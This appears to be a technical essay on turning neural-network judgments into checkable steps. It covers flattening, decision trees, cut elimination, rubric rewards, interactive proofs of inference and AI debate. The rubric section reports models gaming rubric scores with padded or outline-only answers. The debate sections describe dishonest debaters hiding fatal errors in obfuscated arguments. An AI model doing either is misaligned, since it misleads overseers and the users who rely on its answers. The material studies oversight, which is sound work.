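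This success is consistent with the earlier negative results, because shallow models can weakly approximate deep quadratic functions. With d inputs, the first-level pairs account for 1/log₂ d of the function's mean square, or 10% for 1,024 inputs, and there are few enough possible pairs for a shallow model to include them all. A deep network can therefore learn these pairs first, then use each level to find the next. If the target contained only products of 32 or more inputs, no pair would correlate with it, and the first layer would learn nothing that later layers could use. Similarly, in the fractal experiments, deep networks learned the fine detail only when enough of the examples reflected the coarse structure.

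A learned function can therefore become more accurate in stages as depth increases, with a rough version available at each smaller depth. Flattening such a function will probably produce a short list that is partly right but becomes hard to improve.

### Copying deep networks into shallow ones

Experimenters have also tried to flatten trained networks. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the numerical outputs of a large trained network, the teacher, on many examples, instead of learning the original labels. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) used students with a single non-linear hidden layer. The main task was to identify the sounds in TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech. The teacher was a group of nine convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of the input.

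| Network on TIMIT | Weights | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 8,000 units, original labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 2,000 units, original labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| One hidden layer of 8,000 units, copying the teacher | 12 million | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer of 400,000 units, copying the teacher | 180 million | 20.0% |
| A single convolutional network | 13 million | 19.5% |
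| The teacher | 125 million | 18.5% |

The shallow student with 8,000 units was slightly more accurate than the deep network with the same number of weights. The same shallow network did worse when trained on the original labels, so its size did not explain the lower accuracy. Ba and Caruana concluded that depth may make learning easier without always being essential to the function learned. A shallow student needed 14 times as many weights as the single convolutional network to come close to its accuracy, a substantial increase but far from an exponential one.

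Shallow students had more trouble matching deep teachers on images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Ba and Caruana had to give the student one convolutional layer, and even with 70 million weights its error was 14.2%, compared with 11.0% for its teacher. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) repeated the test in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* with a better teacher, a group of 16 networks that each had eight convolutional layers and had a combined accuracy of 93.8%. They searched automatically for the best layer widths and training settings for every type and size of student, so that any failure would be less likely to result from poor tuning.

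| Student on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy with 1 million weights | Accuracy with 31.6 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, no convolution | 65.8% | 70.2% |
| Five hidden layers, no convolution | 66.4% | 71.5% |
| One convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| Two convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| Three convolutional layers | 90.7% | 92.3% |
| Four convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% |

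The largest student with one convolutional layer was slightly less accurate than the smallest with two. Successive, roughly threefold increases in the number of weights improved the student with a single hidden layer by 2.4 points, then 1.3, then 0.7. But four extra hidden layers without convolution barely helped, so most of the gap between the flattest student and the teacher comes from convolution, not depth. Among the convolutional students, going from one layer to four added about five to seven points.

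Both papers used networks that are tiny by today's standards, but their results bear on flattening more directly than most of the theorems do. In these experiments, how well flattening works depends heavily on the task. A student network's failure does not prove that no good flat form exists, because the student may have failed only because it needed better training, as Ba and Caruana's shallow networks did when trained on the original labels. A student that matches its teacher's average accuracy may also still differ from it on unusual inputs, where a check would matter most.

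### Layers in language models

A related question is how much of its depth a language model uses. Gromov and colleagues deleted blocks of consecutive layers from open models and briefly retrained what was left in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024). Accuracy on question-answering tests fell little until they had removed a large fraction of the layers, up to half in some models.

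Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families. Compared with layers in the first half of a model, layers in the second half changed its internal state much less and had less effect on later computation when skipped. They found no evidence that the models used more layers on questions that required combining more facts. When they fitted linear maps from the layers of a shallower model to those of a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers.

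These models therefore take fewer sequential steps than their number of layers suggests. But a model that has lost half its layers typically still has more than a dozen, while the exponential lower bounds apply to networks with only two or three. Answering benchmark questions may also take fewer steps than making a difficult judgment.

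## Rewriting a learned judgment as checkable steps, 2018 to 2026

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the proposal to supervise difficult tasks in parts into a training method called iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, and copies of the model answer them. The combined answer becomes a training target for an improved model, which can then help with harder questions. The experiments used algorithmic problems that programmers already know how to split up.

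For other judgments, the method relies on factored cognition, the idea that a group can do complex thinking even if each person sees only one small piece of it. The research organisation Ought tested this idea on Roger Ebert's film reviews in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). For each of 49 reviews, an expert who had read the whole text made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built the best case for the claim from a few subclaims, each backed by short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, whereas in debate, a related method, the judge usually sees the whole exchange. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

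When judges saw only the claims, they did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought chose the pass marks afterwards to fit the data, and another plausible choice gave 59%.

Some errors came from badly chosen claims or careless arguments, which practice might fix. Others came from splitting the judgment into steps. For example, one reviewer called a film's characters "kids" and "brats", which made a false claim that they were in high school look well supported. The evidence that they were older was scattered across the review, and no short quotation could convey it. Ought expected larger trees of claims to help with such cases. How much larger the trees must be depends partly on whether steps can reuse each other's results.

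### Three lists for one network

A small ReLU network shows what each form of list costs. It takes two readings, x and y, and has three hidden layers of two units:

u₁ = ReLU(x − y), u₂ = ReLU(y − x)

v₁ = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 4), v₂ = ReLU(4 − u₁ − u₂)

w₁ = ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 2), w₂ = ReLU(2 − v₁ − v₂)

The output is w₁ + w₂. Each pair of units adds up to an absolute value, so the first layer computes the gap between the readings, the second computes how far that gap is from 4, and the third computes how far that distance is from 2.

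These six lines and the final sum are already a list with references. For readings of 9 and 2, the lines give 7, 0, 3, 0, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. A person can check any line from the values it uses, without knowing how the network computed them.

In a tree of steps, w₁ and w₂ each need their own copies of v₁ and v₂, which makes four units. Each of those four needs its own copies of u₁ and u₂, which makes eight more. Including w₁ and w₂, the tree has 14 units.

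For the flat list, let s stand for x − y. The output then equals

2 − ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) + 2·ReLU(−s − 2) − 2·ReLU(s − 4) − 2·ReLU(−s − 4) + 2·ReLU(s − 6) + 2·ReLU(−s − 6).

For s = 7 this is 2 − 7 + 10 − 6 + 2, which is again 1. The flat list has eight units, one more than the number of bends in the function's graph.

Now suppose we add layers of the same kind, each subtracting half as much as the one before.

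| Hidden layers | Units in the list with references | Units in the copied-out tree | Units in the exact flat list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,046 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 60 | 2,147,483,646 | 1,073,741,824 |

The list with references needs one line for each operation, so it grows in proportion to the network's size, whatever function the network computes. Valiant's guess-and-check conversion relied on lists of this kind.

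As with the tent map, the tree doubles with each layer, so 30 layers need 2^30 units at the bottom alone. An ordinary network reuses each unit's output more. If each layer has 100 units and each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before it, five layers give a tree with 100^5, or ten billion, units at the bottom. But copying produces only one possible tree, and another may be much smaller. Parity of n bits, for example, has a tree whose size is proportional to n². It is still unknown whether some function with a small Boolean circuit needs an exponentially large tree.

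A depth separation theorem applies to the flat list if the judgment meets the theorem's conditions. With 30 layers, the exact flat list has a billion units, but the two-unit list ReLU(s − 8) + ReLU(−s − 8), where s is the difference between the readings, is never wrong by more than 2^(−26), about 15 billionths. This is because the exact output never exceeds 2^(−26) while the gap between the readings is below 8 − 2^(−26), and beyond that it rises in a straight line. A judgment is hard to flatten only if every short list makes errors large enough to matter, as with inner product modulo 2.

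### Following one case through a decision tree

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) converts a ReLU network exactly into a decision tree by treating each hidden unit as a yes-or-no test of whether that unit is on. Once we know which first-layer units are on, each second-layer unit receives a known weighted sum of the raw inputs, so its test is also a test of those inputs. The same is true of later layers. A network with d hidden units becomes a tree with d tests on each path and 2^d leaves, and each leaf holds a linear formula for the output.

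For the three-layer network above, this gives 64 leaves. Most are impossible because x − y and y − x cannot both be positive, so only eight remain. In the pruned tree, any case takes three tests. For readings of 9 and 2, a person checks whether the gap x − y exceeds 0, 4 and 6. The gap is 7, so it exceeds all three, and the formula at that leaf, x − y − 6, gives 1. With 30 layers, the pruned tree has about a billion leaves, but any case takes only 30 tests.

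Checking a single verdict can therefore be quick even when nobody could read the whole tree. But the weights in each test differ from path to path, because they come from multiplying the weights of the units that are on. Anyone who doubts that a test belongs in the tree has to go back through the network's layers.

Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute x² and converted it to a decision tree with 16 leaves, five of which survived pruning. The tree showed that the network had not learned that x² is symmetric, since it used 3.47x − 2.83 for x above 1 but −3.67x − 3.22 for x below −1.16. Conversion quickly becomes impractical as networks grow, because a first layer of 64 units alone produces up to 2^64 branches, about 18 billion billion.

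Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, avoid most of this growth by building only the branches that training examples follow, and adding others when new inputs need them. The tree then has no more leaves than there are examples. It agrees exactly with the network on every branch it contains, but an unusual case may fall on a branch that nobody has built or inspected. Monke and colleagues warn that the trees may be too complex to understand, because each test combines many inputs. They use the trees to calculate how much each input contributes to an output, and report that the method may still be unable to handle large image networks.

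Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that M neurons are enough to represent a decision tree with 2^M leaves. The network can be much smaller than the written-out tree because its branches share weights that the tree has to repeat.

### Proofs without lemmas

Mathematicians avoid the same kind of repetition by using lemmas, intermediate results that they prove once and then cite wherever they are useful. A proof with lemmas is therefore a list with references. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s how to remove the lemmas from any proof in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". Logicians call a step that uses a lemma a cut, and they call Gentzen's procedure cut elimination. Statman and Orevkov later proved that cut elimination can lengthen a proof by more than any fixed number of exponentials.

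*Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (Buss, 2012) gives an example in which 0 is reachable, and x + 1 is reachable whenever x is. Without lemmas, a proof that 65,536 is reachable must use the second rule 65,536 times. A proof that skipped the step from some number n to n + 1 would fail, because everything it assumed would still be true if only the numbers up to n were reachable. This resembles the argument that a flat list for parity cannot leave out any odd pattern.

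Lemmas make the proof much shorter. Call x a good exponent if adding 2^x to any reachable number gives another reachable number. The second rule makes 0 a good exponent. If x is good, then so is x + 1, because adding 2^x twice is the same as adding 2^(x+1). Sixteen of these steps show that 16 is good, so 2^16 = 65,536 is reachable. We can then treat good exponents as we treated reachable numbers, and get to 16 = 2^4 in four steps. Each further level of lemmas adds another exponential to the number we can reach. The next level after 65,536 reaches 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits. The proof with lemmas grows only modestly with each level, but a proof without them needs at least as many steps as the number it reaches.

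This is far worse than the doubling in the ReLU network. The lemmas hold "for any reachable number", so each use can apply them to a different number, and removing one lemma multiplies the uses of the lemmas below it. In propositional logic, which has no "for all", removing lemmas lengthens a proof at most exponentially. Buss showed that in first-order logic the height of the tower of exponentials can nearly equal the nesting depth of the formulas in the lemmas. *Don't eliminate cut* (Boolos, 1984) advises against removing lemmas in practice.

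Proofs without lemmas are easier to check in one way, because they use only the terms in the axioms and the theorem. A reader of the shorter proof first has to understand what a good exponent is. Similarly, a flat list refers only to the raw facts of a case, while a list with references introduces intermediate quantities that may be unfamiliar.

### Lines that people can check but not understand

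The intermediate quantities in the small ReLU network are easy to name, such as the gap between two readings. A trained language model has far more of them, and most have no obvious names. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, has about seven billion weights, so it performs roughly seven billion multiplications for each word or part of a word it processes. A person checking one multiplication a second would need about 220 years to finish. Methods that check a long computation by sampling can reduce the work, but they do not give the individual steps any clearer meaning.

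A typical line would be an instruction to multiply the result of one earlier line by 0.0173 and add the product to the result of another. A person can check this arithmetic without learning whether the model judged the case well. Checking every line this way shows only that the list reproduces the network, including any mistakes. To assess the judgment itself, a person needs lines about things they can evaluate independently, such as whether a building's exits are clear.

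There are reasons to expect that such lines exist for many judgments. A few intermediate results can prevent an exponential blow-up, as the ten block parities did for the parity of 100 bits. The deep quadratic functions of Ren and colleagues also suggest that gradient descent finds intermediate results most easily when each already helps to predict the answer. Such a step has some meaning on its own, and a person could test it against cases. Experts also teach their judgment partly through shared concepts, and these concepts can help models. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked language models of various sizes to score practitioner-approved medical answers and altered versions of them. Models of every size picked out the approved answer more often when given a written list of criteria for the question, and the smaller models gained most.

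Training rewards a network for its final output, not for producing intermediate results that people have words for. Experts' judgments may not break down neatly either. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied how far physicians disagreed about whether medical answers met written criteria. Specific cases accounted for 81.8% of the variance, and differences between criteria and between physicians accounted for the rest. The best explanations they found each covered about 3%. One was missing information in the case, which more than doubled the odds of disagreement, so better questions might remove some of it. But most of the disagreement had no description that could be turned into another criterion.

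Depth separation theorems cannot settle this dispute, because they concern only the number of steps, not whether a person can understand them. A small deep network can always be written as a short list of steps that refer to earlier results, but a readable version of that list might be much longer, or might be right only most of the time. A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, is readable, but it need not match the computation that produced the answer.

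### Adding up evidence from image patches

In practice, people often make the final step simple and leave the items it combines complicated. Brendel and Bethge (2019) did this for photographs in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. Their networks, called BagNets, score the evidence for each object class separately in each small square patch of an image, then average each class's scores over the patches. The positions of the patches don't affect the result.

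On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, a model that added up local features from 33-by-33-pixel patches of 224-by-224-pixel images ranked the correct class among its top five guesses 87.6% of the time. With 17-by-17 patches, it scored 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. The conventional deep network VGG-16 scored 90.1%. Older methods that added up local features had reached at most about 75%.

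Because the final step is an average, one can see exactly how much each patch contributed. For the tench, a large fish, the strongest evidence often came from human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers are often photographed holding their catch. A readable list is supposed to expose this sort of error. Brendel and Bethge point out that the simple total also has a weakness, since a picture of five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of one.

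VGG-16 combined evidence in a fairly similar way. When Brendel and Bethge masked several distant parts of an image at once, the effect on VGG-16's output was close to the sum of the effects of masking each part alone. Deeper, more accurate networks departed further from this pattern, which suggests that they made more use of relations between distant parts.

BagNets show that combining the evidence can be almost flat for this task, but they still use a deep network to produce that evidence. A modified ResNet-50, which has about 50 layers, turns the 3,267 numbers in each 33-by-33 colour patch into class scores. Someone can see that the fingers counted towards "tench" without being able to follow how the network recognised them. Urban and colleagues also required the early layers of their student networks to be shallow, and accuracy on photographs fell much further.

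### Scoring answers with rubrics

Developers of language models use a similar arrangement when they score answers with a rubric, a list of written criteria with points attached. One of the largest examples is HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 doctors from 60 countries. It contains 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. GPT-4.1 is used to check whether an answer meets each criterion, and the points are totalled. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's results match doctors' judgments about as often as doctors match one another.

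Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics for training as well as testing. A language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each question, usually with a good reference answer to work from. A second model judged the answers of the model being trained, and reinforcement learning adjusted the trained model to earn higher scores. In the simplest version, the second model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

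In one example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the safe initial dose is about 150. The rubric has seven criteria, including two essential ones weighted 1.0 each, and the weights total 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except recommending the safe dose still scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 81%.

Rubrics nevertheless worked better than asking the judge for an overall mark out of ten. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, models trained on such marks scored 23.9%, while those trained on rubrics scored 34.8% when physicians wrote the rubrics and 35.9% when a model that had seen reference answers wrote them. For both rubric results, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score, which worked better overall than the fixed weighted sum. Using one rubric for all questions did worse than writing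 a rubric for each. Much of the judgment therefore lay in choosing the right criteria for each case and weighing them together, and language models did both.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, generated checklists for 130,000 instructions. A model with 72 billion parameters scored each item 25 times and averaged the results, and short programs handled items such as counting letters. Training on these scores was the only method they compared that improved a seven-billion-parameter model on all five of their benchmarks. In early trials, however, the model sometimes learned to outline the answer instead of giving it, so they added an item with the maximum weight to every checklist, asking whether the response directly addressed the request in a suitable style. This in effect put part of the overall judgment back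 as a single item.

### When the total rises and the answers get worse

Several studies in 2026 examined what happens when models are trained heavily to score well on a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished mistakes in judging rubric items from gaps in the rubric itself. They trained models with a weak judge and a strong one, then had three leading models review the results. With the weak judge on medical questions, all three reviewers rejected 39% of newly earned credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement or only implied a required claim.

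Even with the strong judge, reviewers who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while reviewers who saw only the answers preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A rubric can therefore produce a misleading score even when the judge gets nearly every item right.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of this problem to the final sum. It compares two scores, rubric coverage and appropriateness. Rubric coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, and appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that reflect physicians' consensus on what matters most. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights.

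| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None on rubrics | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When told only that a baby had a fever, the model trained on the weighted sum replied with nearly 11,000 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% did not restore appropriateness. In a test on answers from the original model, naming one more specific item raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, no more than the effect of rewording the answer.

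The third row of the table uses ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if all its criteria hold. In a group of three equally weighted criteria, if two each hold 10% of the time, independently, meeting the third adds on average 3% of what it would add in a plain sum. If those two each hold 90% of the time, it adds 2.4 times as much as in a plain sum. The model can no longer make up for a missing decision with easy points from the same group, though it can still collect them from other groups. ProRubric also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and letting the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%.

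In circuit terms, the groups add a layer of ANDs between the items and the total. The benefit is much smaller than in the depth separation theorems, and appropriateness stayed well below its original level. The judge also returns one verdict per group, so the extra layer is computed inside another language model, where a person can't check the steps.

Missing criteria also cause problems. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality systematically declined as the total score rose, partly because the rubrics covered them less than others or omitted them. They got better answers by using overall preferences between answers to recover the missing aspects.

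A complete list of criteria may still not settle the verdict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) considers rubrics that define each criterion but give no rule for conflicts, for example between safety and brevity, so a model judge makes the trade-off without recording it. When the study applied an explicit rule to criterion scores from people, the verdict differed from the human evaluator's in 3.9% of the pairs that needed the rule, compared with 0.9% of those in which one answer was at least as good on every criterion. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that rewriting rubrics for clarity without using human verdicts as a guide made model judges agree more with one another but not more with people.

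## Checking a long computation without reading all of it, 2008 to 2026

A person would need centuries to check a language model's arithmetic line by line, but an interactive proof can check the result without anyone reading every line. A powerful computer, called the prover, carries out the computation and then answers questions about it from a much weaker computer, called the verifier. The verifier chooses its questions partly at random, so if the result is wrong, at least one answer will almost certainly fail a simple check.

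### The sum-check protocol

Most fast proofs of this kind use the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. It confirms the sum of a long list of numbers without adding them up again. Suppose four units in a layer have the values 1, 2, 3 and 7, and a unit in the next layer adds them to get 13. We can label the four units 00, 01, 10 and 11 and write all their values as one formula:

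f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y + 3xy.

Setting x and y to 0 or 1 gives the four values. The formula also has values at other inputs, such as f(5, 4) = 75, and the protocol depends on these extra values. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts.

The prover first sends a formula in x, which should be f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The verifier checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum, then picks a random x. The prover then sends a formula in y, which should be f(x, y) for that x. The verifier checks that this second formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the first formula's value at the chosen x. Finally, the verifier picks a random y and compares the second formula's value there with f(x, y) itself.

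| Step | Correct claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 13 | 14 |
| First formula | 3 + 7x | 3 + 8x |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 3 + 10 = 13 | 3 + 11 = 14 |
| Its value at the random x = 5 | 38 | 43 |
| Second formula | 11 + 16y | 11 + 21y |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 11 + 27 = 38 | 11 + 32 = 43 |
| Its value at the random y = 4 | 75 | 95 |
| True value of f(5, 4) | 75 | 75 |

The false formula 3 + 8x passes its first check, but it agrees with the correct one only at x = 0. Unless the verifier picks 0, the prover has to support another false number in the next round. A false claim has one chance in 101 of surviving each round, so over two rounds it gets through at most 2% of the time. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) prove the general bound. For m variables, each raised to at most the power d, a false sum survives with probability at most md/p, where p is the number of values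 the verifier picks from. Practical systems use a p of about 2^124 or more, which makes the risk negligible. A list of a million numbers takes only 20 rounds, because 20 bits are enough to label them all.

### From one layer to the layer below

The last check needs f(5, 4), which depends on every value in the layer, so the verifier cannot compute it for a layer of millions of units without redoing the work. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum solved this problem in 2008 in *Delegating Computation*, and published the full version in 2017. In their protocol, the prover also supplies this number, which becomes a new claim about the layer below.

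Every value of a layer's formula is a weighted sum over the gates in that layer, and each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. Sum-check therefore reduces a claim about one point of a layer's formula to claims about two points of the next formula down. A short exchange then combines these two claims into one. The verifier repeats this for each layer until it reaches the input, which it knows, so it can check the last claim directly.

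For a circuit with n inputs, S gates and depth d, the verifier's work is proportional to n plus d times a power of log S. With a trillion gates in 1,000 layers, d·log S is only about 40,000. The prover's work is polynomial in S. In earlier interactive proofs, even an honest prover needed more than polynomial time for problems that are easy to solve.

The verifier saves little work on a computation that is one long chain, because the depth of such a computation is close to its size. Extreme flattening doesn't help either. The number of gates hardly affects the verifier's work, but the prover has to evaluate every gate, so an exponential increase in gates would exponentially increase the prover's work.

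The theorem applies to circuits with a short description, which the verifier can use in place of the circuit. A trained network has no such description, since its weights follow no known rule. For circuits without a short description, Goldwasser and colleagues add a preparatory stage in which the verifier reads the whole circuit before receiving the input.

### Proofs that a language model was run

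Thaler (2025), in *Sum-check Is All You Need*, argues that the fastest systems for proving general computations are fast because they use sum-check. Several groups have applied it to language models. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) runs the 2008 protocol on a modified version of the transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, and reduces a claim about the network's output to a claim about its input.

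*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that an output was correctly computed by Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. For a text of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), one graphics processor produces the proof in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of about six cents. Proving takes between 41 and 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and a single processor core can check it in 19 seconds, using a short cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights instead of the weights themselves. Anyone with a copy of the model can recompute the fingerprint.

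Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg also describes, handles a model with about 400 billion parameters and keeps the weights secret. Each proof is about 19 megabytes but covers only one token under the default settings.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a much faster check. The prover commits to all the values inside the network, and the verifier inspects only those along a sampled path. On a model with seven billion parameters, checking takes 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier sum-check system. The guarantee is weaker, since a sample can miss errors that affect few values.

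An exact proof also requires exact arithmetic. Language models normally run on rounded decimal numbers, and their results can change with the software or with the number of requests processed together. Solberg therefore converts the model to whole-number arithmetic and proves what the converted version does. On a standard collection of text, the original and converted versions give the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions.

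Like a line-by-line check, these proofs show only that a particular network produced a particular output, not that its judgment is right. Checking the judgment would require asking people some questions, and nobody can write a person's answer as a formula for sum-check. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) models human judgment as an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings are unknown. Standard single-prover proofs stop working when the computation consults an oracle. According to Chen, Kalai and Xi, this led researchers to add a second, opposing prover.

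### Two players and one line of argument

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The full case for either destination is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows a single path through it. Because each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, that path should lead to the point that the answer depends on.

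Their clearest mathematical example is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,026 primes below 2^20, which is one too many. She must also say how many lie below 2^19. If she gives the correct number, 43,390, she is claiming 38,636 primes in the upper half, where there are only 38,635, so Bob challenges the upper half. After 20 halvings, Alice is making a false claim about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. The judge has done 20 small subtractions and one primality test instead of about a million tests.

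Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle every problem in PSPACE this way if both players play optimally. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the question, even if it needs exponential time. The proof uses a textbook result that any problem in PSPACE can be turned into a game with polynomially many moves, in which a fast program can tell who has won. The answer is yes exactly when the first player can force a win. With only one statement from one player, the judge can settle problems in NP, and each further turn adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy.

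*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits of the debate proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. If a circuit of s gates computes the answer, log s + 3 bits are enough, or about 33 for a billion gates.

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger used the same measure to compare proposals for supervising AI. Debate and iterated amplification both reach PSPACE. Debate with cross-examination, where a player can question a copy of the opponent about earlier statements, reaches NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Schemes that let participants refer to texts too long for anyone to read can reach every yes-or-no problem a computer program can settle. His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses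 EXP*, raised the result for a basic form of amplification to EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

These classes describe what a judge could learn from players of unlimited ability. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that no AI system is likely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, let alone those in PSPACE, and argues that a theory of oversight should start from what systems can learn. The objection seems right for learned judgments, since a network of manageable size has already computed them. For such judgments, the important question is whether an honest player can win without doing far more work than the network did.

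### Flaws that neither player can find

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with this claim in *Debate update*. After testing debate with human players and judges and fixing several weaknesses in the rules, they found that a dishonest player can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had no solution and thought it might also limit amplification.

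Factoring shows how this can happen. Let N be the product of two unknown 300-digit primes. Bob can quickly verify that N is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. Alice claims that N is prime and splits the claim into 1,000 subclaims, each stating that N has no factor in one part of the range from 2 to its square root. One subclaim must be false. Bob has to challenge one but can't tell which is false, so he picks the right one about once in 1,000 tries. Even then, Alice can split that range again without knowing where the factor lies.

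The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he insists there is an error somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a correct argument. The prime-counting debate worked because Bob could do the counting himself. A single path is good evidence about the whole tree only if the players can find the branch that matters.

### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid obfuscation is to forbid arguments that leave steps unexplained. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the honest player needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and people answer the same number of questions however long the computation is. For a long contract, people would judge only a small, fixed number of sentences.

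Human judgments vary, so the protocol also covers computations whose steps are partly random. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes a version with cross-examination. One player claims that the computation ends in "yes" at least two thirds of the time and goes through it step by step, stating the probability of each next result. The opponent can stop at any step and dispute the stated probability, and the judge settles the dispute by asking for several human judgments on that step alone. The 2023 paper includes a Lean formalization of its main theorem for such random judgments.

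This protocol is difficult to use because somebody has to write out the full argument in steps that people can judge. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In effect, the players produce a complete list with references, and the judge reads one line. The list can be far longer than a person could read, but it must be short enough for the players to write, and its lines must make sense to people. The protocol doesn't help if the readable version of a judgment is exponentially longer than the network's own computation.

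### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shorter, branching kind of argument but changes Bob's task. Alice still splits her claim into subclaims. Bob now estimates the probability that each one is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

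In the factoring example, Bob can give every range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, which is correct on average because 999 of the 1,000 ranges contain none. Alice can't gain by disputing any estimate unless she knows where the factor is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. Their proof builds his strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, so it assumes that her strategy is fixed first and he adapts to it.

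Some correct arguments also fail. If N really were prime, every range would have a 100% chance of containing no factor, but Bob could still say 99.9%. The conclusion would depend on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in each estimate. The theorem therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. In a code review, for instance, she could supply many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one of them would have little effect on the case for the program. The guarantee also requires that she can solve the subclaims herself.

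An honest Bob can win on average against a false claim even when the argument is unstable, so the protocol may reject sound work but should not reward obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust any argument that depends on the exact probabilities of many vague judgments. But nobody has shown how many difficult judgments have stable arguments, and a research result that depends on a long chain of delicate steps may have no stable argument.

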